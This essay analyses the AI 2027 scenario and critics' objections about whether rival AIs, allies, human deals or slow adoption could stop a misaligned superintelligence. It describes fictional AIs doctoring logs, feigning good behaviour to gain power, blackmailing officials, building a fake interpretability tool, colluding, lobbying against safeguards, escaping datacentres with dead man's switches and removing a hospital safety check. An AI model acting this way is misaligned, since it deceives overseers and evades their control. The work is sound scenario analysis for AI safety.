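A rival's AI might also notice what OpenBrain's AI was doing. The day after AI 2027 appeared, a blogger named Sergey pointed out in *LessDoom* (2025) that its takeover relies on identical AIs that share a memory humans can't read and have no equals elsewhere. Sergey counted four companies with models at roughly the same level (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) and a possible fifth in China. A misaligned AI would have to act without the other four companies' AIs noticing, or persuade them all to help. Sergey thought they would help only if they were misaligned in the same way.

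That last step is too strong. AIs with different goals can both want humans out of the way, as Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart do. Several independent companies also might not produce very different AIs. Demski noted that even hundreds of them would use similar methods and data.

In the race ending by Kokotajlo and colleagues, only DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI of early 2028, really understands what is going on, because it recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself. It could tell Beijing, which could tell everyone else, but it is also misaligned, so it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead. American leaders might not have listened to a warning from Beijing anyway. In a comment under Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo said they wouldn't trust a Chinese-designed AI to check OpenBrain's, "nor should they".

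In *AI-2027 Response*, the LessWrong writer Gatlen doubts that the two AIs could agree so easily. DeepCent-2 is much weaker, so it can't tell whether Agent-5 is cheating in the design of their joint successor. Merging two sets of values might also take longer than the humans would allow. Gatlen suggests the AIs might prefer a lottery. Suppose a fight had a 50 per cent chance of destroying both, a 40 per cent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10 per cent chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. Both would do better to agree to delete one of them at random, with Agent-5 surviving 80 per cent of the time. But nobody could enforce the deletion, so Gatlen isn't confident in that either.

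Kokotajlo and colleagues do offer a way to enforce the successor deal. Each side replaces its chips gradually while inspectors watch. If one side defected when the work was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already ran Consensus-1, as well as everything its adversary had. This makes cheating on the replacement dangerous, but it doesn't help DeepCent-2 check the design, so Gatlen's used-car problem remains.

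If the talks failed, humans might benefit. Gatlen points out that even a weaker AI could persuade China to bomb American datacentres, or convince the world that both AIs should be shut down. The second would be a reversal of course, brought about by an AI acting for purely selfish reasons.

### How close a rival would have to be

Kokotajlo's main answer to Buterin is that by 2028 humans have no second-strongest AI working for them. He imagines the leading companies and their AIs buying up their competitors, partnering with them or driving them out of business with better products. OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs, or AIs derived from them, then develop nearly all the wonderful new technology. The American projects merge in the slowdown ending, and Kokotajlo imagines a merger in the race ending too, although the published text doesn't mention one.

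This is a large omission. In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and American companies together have 70 per cent, so OpenBrain's domestic rivals own about half of the world's total. The White House plans to give some of the rivals' share to OpenBrain only if America's lead is threatened, and AI 2027 never describes anyone carrying out the plan. Gatlen thinks the political influence of companies like Google and Meta, and of Elon Musk, would stop the government from favouring one firm or combining them all. A merger is more plausible in 2028 than in August 2027, because by then Agent-5 is advising the officials who would have to approve it. But the rivals have already lobbied against OpenBrain once, and they would have months to try again.

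Gatlen also finds it inconsistent that DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain while the other American companies drop out of the story. Theft explains most of the difference. China stole Agent-2 and had spies passing on OpenBrain's research secrets until August. The other American companies had no such help, and the models they release in July 2027 are only approaching what OpenBrain had in January.

A gap of that size worries Kokotajlo even if the rival's AI is trustworthy. He thinks an AI six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could find a strategy the weaker one hadn't thought of or sabotage its countermeasures. In September 2027, OpenBrain is making about a year of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, even a three-month gap would amount to about thirteen years of progress.

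He would feel more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, even while AIs were rapidly improving AI, and at least one of them had an aligned AI. But he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months. If he is right, the companies that stay within three months of the frontier will mostly be ones that skipped that work. A company could do the work and stay that close only if it started with a lead or its competitors were delayed too.

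Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems fine when both the takeover and the roll-out of physical infrastructure take years. How convincing this is depends on what the rival is trying to do. Air filters designed six months later would be nearly as good. If two otherwise equal robot economies double every year, the one that starts six months later is about 30 per cent smaller, which is a handicap but not a crushing one. The lag matters much more in a contest of hacking or deception, because the stronger AI doesn't have to wait for anything to be built. Davidson also took Buterin's argument as a reason not to concentrate AI development in a single national project, since having one trustworthy AI would help even if the other companies' AIs weren't trustworthy.

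### Whether humans could bid for an AI's help

Finnveden argued that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they could probably coordinate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would side with each other rather than with some group of humans. A single defector could inform on the rest, and humans could openly offer a reward for the information.

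The two of them then compared what each side could promise. Davidson thought humans had the advantage because they have courts and contracts that they are committed to upholding. An AI plotting a takeover is breaking the law and lying, which makes its promises to fellow plotters less believable. He likened the plotters to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after they win. Humans might not have to offer an enormous amount either. If an AI gets less out of each additional resource, it could prefer a modest but secure share to a gamble on everything.

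Finnveden favours trying such deals but doesn't think they reliably prevent a takeover. An AI that wants as much as possible won't settle for a modest share, and he puts the chance of humans credibly offering a large one below 50 per cent, even supposing that the offer would work. A few individuals could give an AI a bitcoin wallet, but without a government's backing they would find it hard to give it legal rights that later governments couldn't take away. The AIs could arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. Once the AIs are clever enough, humans might not be able to judge which of them was telling the truth about the others. Davidson thinks some evidence would stay easy to understand, such as a recorded attempt by an AI to copy itself out of a datacentre.

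Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, rejected deals altogether, arguing that humans couldn't check whether a superintelligence was keeping its side and that it would betray them once they stopped being useful. Davidson didn't go that far, but he accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually get good at making deals while humans might well not.

In the race ending, hardly anyone in Washington has a reason to offer Agent-5 a deal, since American leaders think it is already on their side. China's leader, who is frightened of misalignment by November 2027, has a much better reason to offer one to DeepCent's AI. That AI is also weaker than Agent-5 and suspicious of it. The most promising version of Davidson's idea is probably an offer from Beijing that winter, before the two AIs agree on terms with each other, though Beijing would first have to accept that its own AI's loyalty depended on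 what it was offered.

### Three companies a month apart

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026) reruns the story with closer competition. Two fictional American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, enter 2027 one month behind OpenBrain. In another large change, Agent-4 fights back when it expects humans to shut it down. The scenario also has a somewhat more competent government, slightly easier alignment and more persuasive AIs, so competition doesn't explain everything that goes better.

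At first, competition leads companies to release powerful AI sooner, because each needs customers and investors. In early summer, NeuroMorph's model updates the software that dispenses drugs in a hospital network. To make the system faster, the model removes a safety check, despite having identified the risk of overdoses, and four intensive-care patients die. After protests in several states, Congress requires the companies to submit their leading models for national security tests and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 per cent, while OpenBrain keeps its share at 3 per cent.

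The public is already angry when the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. The two models spend a week designing hundreds of experiments and searching each other's memories. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its makers, but Agent-4 has doctored its own logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The human scientists conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, but the President still shuts it down.

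This is a reversal on uncertain evidence, which doesn't happen in the race ending. Elara-3 makes the decision much less painful because the United States can give up its best AI and still have one nearly as good. The rival's AI also provides evidence about Agent-4, but only after the President has forced OpenBrain to open its records. Sergey's argument depends on that step because an AI at another company can't see inside Agent-4.

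It all comes slightly too late. Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy joins forces with the Chinese AI at DeepCent, as Finnveden would expect. In November it posts itself online and writes to the leaders of dozens of countries, claiming that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, start running it. In this version, foreign states are as likely to shelter the dangerous AI as to resist it.

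On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten nuclear retaliation if American AI development continues. The misaligned AIs estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over, so they negotiate with Elara-3 instead. Under the deal, humans keep the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe. The arms-control treaty covering the deal requires the signatories to switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for the first few months, until better ways of checking compliance are ready.

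Kokotajlo found the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but said that similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The good result also depends on Elara-3 being aligned, and the author admits to being more hopeful about that than the rest of the team. With three misaligned AIs, the mutual testing might have produced three sets of false accusations or a conspiracy. Within weeks of Agent-4's shutdown, the government sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Even in this scenario, competition between American companies lasts less than a year, which rather supports Kokotajlo's guess about mergers.

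### The gap at the end of 2026

The leading American companies are currently much closer together than OpenBrain and its domestic rivals are in AI 2027. In late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 60 points, passing Opus 5.5.

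Models rank differently on other tests. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, reports that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tie at about 174 on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work but called it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was also weaker in software. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that it set a record in mathematics but scored three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software. A small lead in software may matter more than the overall ranking suggests, because an AI would use software engineering to speed up AI research.

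Anyone running a defensive AI on their own machines would be further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap for models anyone can download. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A European ministry that wanted an AI independent of both OpenBrain and China would therefore face a lag close to the six months that Kokotajlo considers too long.

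On these figures, at least two American companies comfortably meet his three-month condition. But the figures cover only public models, and the condition applies to a period when AI is improving itself very quickly. Parekh notes that OpenAI has an unreleased model that beats its public ones on the company's own measure of how well a model predicts text. If its competitors don't have equally good unreleased models, the race is less close than it looks, and outsiders may not find out for months. The public in the race ending is in the same position in July 2027, when it gets a cheap, weaker version of what OpenBrain uses internally.

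### What allied governments control

America's allies also find out late. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release to outsiders, so Britain doesn't know about the models OpenBrain keeps for itself. In August 2027 the White House gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3. They learn from the October leak that they have been looking at obsolete models. Europeans protest, but nobody in the story tries to cut off anything that OpenBrain needs.

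Allied states could cut off several things that American AI companies need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses those machines, and in August 2027 it still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with those chips. Some friendly countries also host American companies' datacentres, as the Emirates do in the three-company scenario.

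A government could cut the electricity to a datacentre within hours. OpenBrain would lose only what it ran there, and copies of Agent-5 elsewhere would keep running.

A halt to Taiwanese chip exports would be far more serious but slower. Manufacturers take several months to make and package an advanced chip, so new American datacentres would start running short of chips once deliveries already on their way had arrived. A Dutch ban on exporting lithography machines would be slower still, and might not reduce chip output for a year or more, because a chipmaker needs months to install a new machine and bring it into full production. ASML could do damage sooner by withholding spare parts and engineers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its machines in Taiwan remotely, a precaution against a Chinese invasion.

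None of this turns off the chips that OpenBrain already owns. In October 2025 China blocked exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Dutch-based chipmaker, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Carmakers were warning of stoppages within weeks, and the Dutch suspended the takeover order in November. Car factories are unusually vulnerable to an export ban because every car they build needs new chips, whereas a datacentre can keep running its existing chips for years.

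If Taiwan had stopped chip exports in the week of the leak, OpenBrain would still have finished Agent-5 in November. The shortage would matter more during 2028, when Agent-5 needs chips for robots, weapons and factories. It could also delay the hardware swap of 2029. In the three-company scenario, the AIs expect to need nearly a year to make enough new chips for their treaty. If those chips were still made in Taiwan on Dutch machines, either government could block Consensus-1. But by then Agent-5 might have its own supply. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) expects the AIs to build their own equivalents of TSMC and the Korean memory factories as soon as humans allow it.

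A threat to cut off supplies can work before any shortage begins, and a president who faced such a threat in October 2027 might at least have to bargain. But Washington can make threats too, because Taiwan relies on American protection against China, and ASML buys the light sources for its best machines from its own subsidiary in San Diego. Washington has so far put more pressure on The Hague than the reverse, and that pressure is largely why the Dutch have never allowed ASML to sell those machines to China.

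The three-company scenario gives allies a more formal role. In November 2027 the United States offers its closest allies seats on the Oversight Committee, with votes on a few very important decisions. In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 in favour of Agent-4 in October 2027, so three allied votes against would have changed the result. The AI Futures Project's list of these allies includes the Five Eyes countries, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan.

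In his reply to Buterin about foreign defences, Kokotajlo says that secure networks and power grids might save France from a sudden, total defeat, but that France would have to beat Consensus-1's army to stop it from winning. By 2030 that army consists of huge numbers of robots and drones from both US and Chinese factories.

Finnveden pointed out that Buterin had meant to prevent any one AI from commanding such a force. The US government might want several companies to supply its military AI, so different units could end up with different systems. The Pentagon set some precedent in July 2025 by signing contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though it then spent much of 2026 trying to get rid of one of them. Finnveden still worried that the different systems might all be misaligned and collude. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could arm itself in this safer way but predicted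 that it wouldn't. Doing so would lose time against China, the government had already decided in late 2027 that OpenBrain's AIs were safe, and those AIs would be lobbying against the idea.

France also has nuclear-armed submarines, so it could do great damage in a war without winning it. Agent-5 is wary of human nuclear weapons for this reason, at least until the new missile interceptors of 2029. But France's deterrent exists to protect France, and a threat to use it against an ally over a datacentre in Texas would not be credible.

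The robot army in Kokotajlo's reply doesn't exist yet in the winter of 2027, so an allied government that acted then wouldn't have to defeat it. It would be pressuring an American president with a damaging embargo while OpenBrain's staff could probably still switch off Agent-5. But it would have to risk its alliance with the United States over a leaked memo and some circumstantial evidence.

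## The authors' case that a trusted AI would forestall any reversal

Most of these objections assume that somebody with the power to stop Agent-5 would want to use it. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that plenty of people still have that power in December 2027. Their answer is that hardly any of them would see a reason to act, and that Agent-5 would work to keep it that way. They never set this out in one place, but the race ending and Kokotajlo's later comments add up to an argument in five steps:

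1. A misaligned AI that wants power behaves well, because good behaviour wins it more power.
2. Officials have already judged the AI safe, and each month without an incident makes them more confident.
3. Fear of China makes every precaution look expensive.
4. People who warn about the AI lose credibility as the disasters they predicted fail to arrive.
5. Congress, the courts and the armed forces therefore keep their powers but have no wish to use them.

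### How trust builds up

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-4 to a chief executive who complies with regulations only as far as he must and dreams of the day someone scraps them. Agent-5 is more disciplined and does something nefarious, such as blackmailing an unusually stubborn official, only when it is extremely sure of getting away with it. Its overseers therefore see much the same behaviour as they would from an AI that shared their goals.

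That makes quiet months only weak evidence that the AI is aligned. Suppose an official initially sees an even chance that the AI is misaligned, and that half of all misaligned AIs would give themselves away within a year while the other half never would. After a quiet year, the official should put the chance of misalignment at one in three. Further quiet shouldn't change that number, because any misaligned AI that hasn't given itself away by then never will. Officials in the race ending go wrong by letting their confidence keep rising.

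Agent-5 also knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop, and makes sure none turns up. It even builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless. Anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

The argument that a quiet period builds trust is much stronger for mid-2028 than for OpenBrain's first decision to give Agent-5 more autonomy, when the quiet had lasted only a few weeks. AI 2027 explains why the committee is so easy to win over in November 2027 by saying the committee decided "months ago" that things were probably fine, but that vote was in October.

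In a comment on Kokotajlo's copy of Buterin's essay, Lifland pointed out another weak spot. If the AIs have worked out how to detect misalignment, they have to keep the method from humans. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that an AI only somewhat better than humans might struggle to do it for long. The slowdown ending, which he helped write, depends on this difficulty. OpenBrain adds several dozen outside researchers to the ten or so it already has, questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about their past research, catches them contradicting each other, and shuts Agent-4 down. This ending requires only two of the committee's ten members to vote differently.

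The argument against a pause also changes rather oddly, from the fear in October that China would catch up to the claim in November that America is winning. Politicians do reason like this, but the November argument is much weaker, because China is by then offering a pause on both sides, which would let the United States keep its lead.

By 2028, the people who warned about AI are mocked. The public remembers predictions of AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which came true. Many of those predictions concerned people misusing AI, and Agent-5 does refuse to help people with malicious plans, as a footnote confirms its safety case correctly claims. Its good record on misuse thus leads people to trust an AI that is dangerous for a different reason. The remaining sceptics object that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, and their opponents reply that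 nothing bad has happened.

Misplaced trust also protected the fraudster Bernard Madoff. From 2000 onwards, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission detailed warnings about him. The agency had ample power to check Madoff's trades and investigated him more than once, but it missed the fraud, partly because its staff accepted his explanations. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, when clients frightened by the financial crisis asked for more money than he had. The case supports the claim that a regulator can have all the powers it needs and fail to use them properly. It also shows that an outside shock can end misplaced trust before any official sees through the deception.

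### Why Washington would not build in safeguards

Kokotajlo gave three reasons why the United States wouldn't spread its military AI across several suppliers: it would lose time to China, the government had already judged OpenBrain's AIs to be safe, and those AIs would lobby against the change. He added that everything officials had seen since late 2027 would have confirmed that judgement.

Armed forces sometimes pay for a second supplier as insurance, even during an arms race. In 1984 the US Air Force split its orders for fighter engines between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, having relied on Pratt & Whitney alone until then. But it did so after years of visible trouble with the Pratt & Whitney engine, and Agent-5 shows no such problems.

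Trusting someone doesn't usually end precautions. The American military screens the people who handle nuclear weapons for reliability, and still doesn't let any of them work on a weapon alone. An official could likewise support a second AI supplier without accusing Agent-5 of anything. But Agent-5 would be lobbying against the idea from inside every important office in Washington, and the nuclear rules faced no such opposition.

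The case therefore depends mostly on Agent-5's political skill. Without it, cost and complacency are ordinary obstacles that a determined defence secretary can sometimes overcome. That skill also comes into play fairly late, because cabinet members don't start consulting Agent-5 until December 2027. Officials who wanted safeguards in October would have faced formidable resistance from an AI company, a frightened White House and the China argument, but not superhuman political skill.

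Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a well-known pessimist about AI, doubted in the same discussion that people would prepare even if there were no such lobbying. He asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. This is only one example, but it fits Kokotajlo's view that defences tend to arrive after the harm.

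### The comparison with OpenAI

OpenBrain's own employees might still notice that something was wrong, but Kokotajlo uses a comparison with OpenAI to explain why that might not be enough. When OpenAI does little to limit its own power, some people conclude that it has bad intentions, while others think it is behaving reasonably, if not quite as they would like. The evidence fits both views, so those who are suspicious never persuade enough of the others to force a change.

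In 2028, OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, but they can't tell a murderous Agent-5 from one whose priorities differ slightly from theirs. A murderous Agent-5 can run plenty of showy defensive projects while neglecting the few that would get in its way.

Finnveden's objection that OpenAI would respond to pressure from the government and most of civil society has some support. In May 2025, two months before the objection, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its non-profit parent's control of the business after public criticism and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Critics continued to dispute how much real control the non-profit would have, which gives some support to Kokotajlo's side too.

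Kokotajlo conceded the point ("OK, fair") for a company that distrusted Agent-5 throughout, which limits what the comparison can prove. The comparison explains well how suspicion could remain a minority view in a company with contented leaders, but it gives no separate reason to expect the leaders to be contented. That reason still has to come from the October vote and the calm that follows. Unlike the public with OpenAI, OpenBrain can also question copies of its AI separately and compare their answers, which is roughly how the researchers catch Agent-4 in the slowdown ending. But Davidson admitted that OpenBrain was unlikely to put in the effort his own proposed test would take.

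### Ten bodies and one adviser

A shared adviser weakens the objection that a great many institutions would all have to fail for the race ending to happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten bodies could act against Agent-5 and each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do nothing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 89 per cent. If all ten rely on the same adviser and so decide alike, the chance that any of them acts is only 20 per cent.

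A few holdouts make a big difference. If seven bodies share an adviser and three decide for themselves, there are in effect four independent decisions, and the chance that at least one body acts is 59 per cent. Critics should therefore care a great deal about the officials who refuse to use Agent-5 and how quickly they lose influence in the race ending.

Agent-5 also has an interest in what the bodies it advises decide. If it lowered each of ten bodies' chance of acting from 20 to 2 per cent, the chance that at least one acted would fall to 18 per cent, even if they still decided independently. If they also all made the same decision, the chance would be 2 per cent.

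One body is enough if all it has to do is refuse, but few bodies can carry out a reversal alone. The President probably can, for as long as the off-switch works. A congressional committee, a state regulator or an allied government would need others to join in, and the odds then look quite different:

| Bodies that must act | Chance if all ten decide independently | Chance if all ten decide alike |
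|---|---|---|
| At least one | 89% | 20% |
| At least two | 62% | 20% |
| At least three | 32% | 20% |
| At least four | 12% | 20% |

When a reversal requires at least four institutions to act, a shared adviser gives better odds than ten separate judgements because it gets everyone to agree. This would be reassuring if the adviser were honest. Humans could also fail to reverse course because each institution decides for itself and too few act at the same time, a problem that has little to do with trust.

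### Max Harms's route to the same ending

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, expects roughly that kind of failure. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a MIRI essay that presents Harms's views and not the institute's, Harms calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and expects humans to lose control mostly in 2028. Harms reads AI 2027 as making it too late to stop the AI because Agent-5 is superintelligent, whereas in Harms's own version the reason is that humans can't coordinate well enough.

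Harms expects several American companies to stay close together and China to be stronger than the story suggests, so a country that rolled back its AI would immediately fall behind. If both countries paused, enthusiasts would take the models abroad and start again. Only a global moratorium seems likely to work, and Harms thinks that would be extremely hard to achieve. Buterin and Davidson hope that close rivals would keep a dangerous AI in check, but on Harms's view every extra rival is another party that must agree to stop.

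Harms's version also includes warning signs that don't lead to a reversal. By August 2027, several AIs have tried to escape their datacentres or lied to their operators, and hardly anyone except alignment researchers cares. The models are extremely cooperative at other times, so companies treat them like difficult employees and look for better management techniques. The warning signs stay ambiguous, and people in power learn to ignore them.

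Harms's account strengthens Kokotajlo and colleagues' conclusion that a trusted AI would forestall any reversal. Officials in the race ending might stop trusting an AI if it misbehaved publicly early in 2028. But the officials Harms describes would already have seen such misbehavior, so another incident would be less likely to change their minds.

Kokotajlo admitted that real events would be messier than the scenario. He was discussing the killing in 2030, but the admission is a bigger problem for the two years before it, when officials' trust depends on nothing alarming happening. Harms also calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and suggests interruptions such as a war, a major terrorist attack or drastic regulation by Congress. Disorder might give a government a reason to switch everything off, or it might keep the government too busy to think about AI.

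The sharpest disagreement is over how patient the AI would be. Harms points out that Agent-4 will have read AI 2027 and will know that an oversight committee might shut it down, and so expects it to take control of its own machines, copy itself out of the datacentre and set up dead man's switches that fire if OpenBrain turns it off. Harms also expects it to campaign for legal personhood after a shutdown, and thinks countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might be willing to host it.

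Kokotajlo and colleagues thought an AI was less likely to escape the datacentre than to stay put, because somebody would eventually notice an escape, but they added that they "could be wrong". An AI might take the risk if it couldn't reliably pass its goals on to its successor. It might also expect OpenBrain, hurrying to beat China, to respond with hasty and ineffective fixes. Copies outside the datacentre could also move faster, since they would no longer need human approval.

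If Harms is right, institutions have less time than they have in the race ending. OpenBrain might still be able to shut down its own datacentres in December 2027, but copies of the AI would keep running elsewhere. But a botched escape would give OpenBrain's safety team the kind of evidence it lacks in October. If the AI takes such conspicuous risks, the alarms are less likely to always stay ambiguous. The AI Futures Project later moved towards Harms's view in its three-company scenario, where Agent-4 prepares for a shutdown, though the President does order one.

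### The challenge to write a rival scenario

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of AI 2027, with a page on defences that people could start building now, a page on where events first depart from the original, and up to three pages on how the misaligned AIs then fail to take over by about 2035, even though political and corporate leaders trust them. Buterin could instead explain why the leaders wouldn't trust them. Kokotajlo predicted that Buterin would run into trouble. For instance, Buterin wants people to have AI tools that help them resist manipulation, but nobody in the story has the technical ability to build these until 2028, and by then OpenBrain and Agent-5 might be undermining anyone who tried. Kokotajlo said he hoped he was wrong. He also asked Davidson for five pages on how humans might win by making deals with AIs, and Finnveden thought that reading such a story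 might make the idea feel more likely to him.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing policy proposals by writing scenarios. It argues that many proposals for handling advanced AI run into difficulties once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since written such a story for their own advice, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a way to delay superintelligence. On Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*, Kokotajlo discussed why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

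The exercise helps expose missing steps. Someone who claims that "Congress would step in" has to say which committee would act, on what evidence, and on what date, while the AI can still be shut off. Several objections to the race ending get weaker when somebody fills in those details.

A story's believability is a poor guide to its probability, because adding detail makes a story more believable but less likely. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Forecasters gave a higher probability when the question also included a Soviet invasion of Poland, although a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. This is a reason for caution about both AI 2027 and its rivals.

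The challenge is also somewhat unfair to the critics, because they claim that one of many institutions would act at some point in two years, and any single account of how that happens will look contrived. In the illustration, each of the ten bodies will probably do nothing, yet there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them acts. Kokotajlo can reply that a single trusted AI adviser would block them all. The main dispute is whether it would, and one well-written story about one institution can't settle that either way.

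A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that every scenario contains unstated assumptions about who has authority and who can override them. AI 2027 gives the crucial decision to a committee of ten. A writer who gave it to the defence secretary alone could get a different ending from the same memo, but that wouldn't show whether the committee or the secretary would really decide.

A rival scenario can answer Kokotajlo only if it also includes an AI as capable as Agent-5. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five alternative futures. In one of them, Plateau, AI hits technical limits and models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026, a prediction that is already out of date. CFG wants to show how different assumptions create different problems for policymakers. Plateau is useful for that, but it can't show how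 officials would treat a superintelligence they trusted. A direct answer might begin in March 2028 with a president who has consulted Agent-5 every day for three months, and explain why he orders it switched off without first asking its advice.

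## Speed: whether slow organisations would delay the point of no return

In the race ending, Agent-4 finishes building Agent-5 in November 2027, and by December cabinet members, generals and the most powerful legislators consult it for hours a day. Governments rarely adopt anything that quickly. The US Air Force, for example, used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. The adoption lag, the time between an AI becoming able to do something and organisations relying on it to do so, might last years. If so, Agent-5 would spend much of 2028 waiting for approvals while humans could still switch it off.

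### Why organisations adopt AI slowly

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published two weeks after AI 2027 came out. They separate four stages. Invention is developing new methods, such as large language models, and innovation is making products from them. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process through which use grows, and for a disruptive technology it can require changes to organisations, norms and laws. In a World Bank talk of the same name, Narayanan gives a code editor as an example of a product and people making simple apps for themselves as an example of early adoption. On this view, an AI that is extremely good at AI research speeds up invention but does much less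 for the other stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They cite about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, most of which rely on decades-old statistics with a few hand-picked variables. Scott Alexander later quoted this evidence at length in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Newer models are harder to test for every situation they might encounter. A sepsis prediction tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

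In a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, the two added the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene between a laboratory result and its effects. They think this would hold even if AI began improving itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which happens in AI 2027 by the middle of that year.

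The argument also applies less to OpenBrain than to a hospital. OpenBrain deploys Agent-4 to its own researchers, on its own machines, with no regulator to satisfy, so Agent-4 faces almost none of the usual delays in building its successor. These delays start to matter only when Agent-5 depends on people outside the company.

### What both sides accept

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen in *Asterisk*, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft. He, Kapoor and Larsen had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

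All of them accept that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do, only faster and cheaper. Before then, industries hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced the AI is reliable and build the systems to use it. They all expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agree that nobody should give current AIs autonomous control of datacentres, nuclear weapons or government decisions, and that governments should watch for companies automating AI research in secret.

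Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that strong AGI developed and deployed within a decade would not be a normal technology. In that world, they say, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". Agent-5 is far beyond strong AGI. So they doubt the race ending mainly because they think OpenBrain couldn't build Agent-5 on that schedule, since such an AI could only develop through long contact with the real world. A critic who grants that Agent-5 exists but says bureaucracy would hold it up for a decade is going further than they do and needs a separate argument.

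The agreement about critical systems wouldn't help much either. Kokotajlo and his co-authors add that handing important decisions to AIs might make sense once someone has rigorously shown that the AIs are aligned or adequately controlled. Officials in the race ending believe that OpenBrain has shown this.

### Special zones and bomber plants

AI 2027 does include some institutional delays. The Pentagon begins to expand its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, but its procurement rules slow the work. In 2028, new medicines still go through the Food and Drug Administration at an "excruciatingly slow" speed, though faster than ever before.

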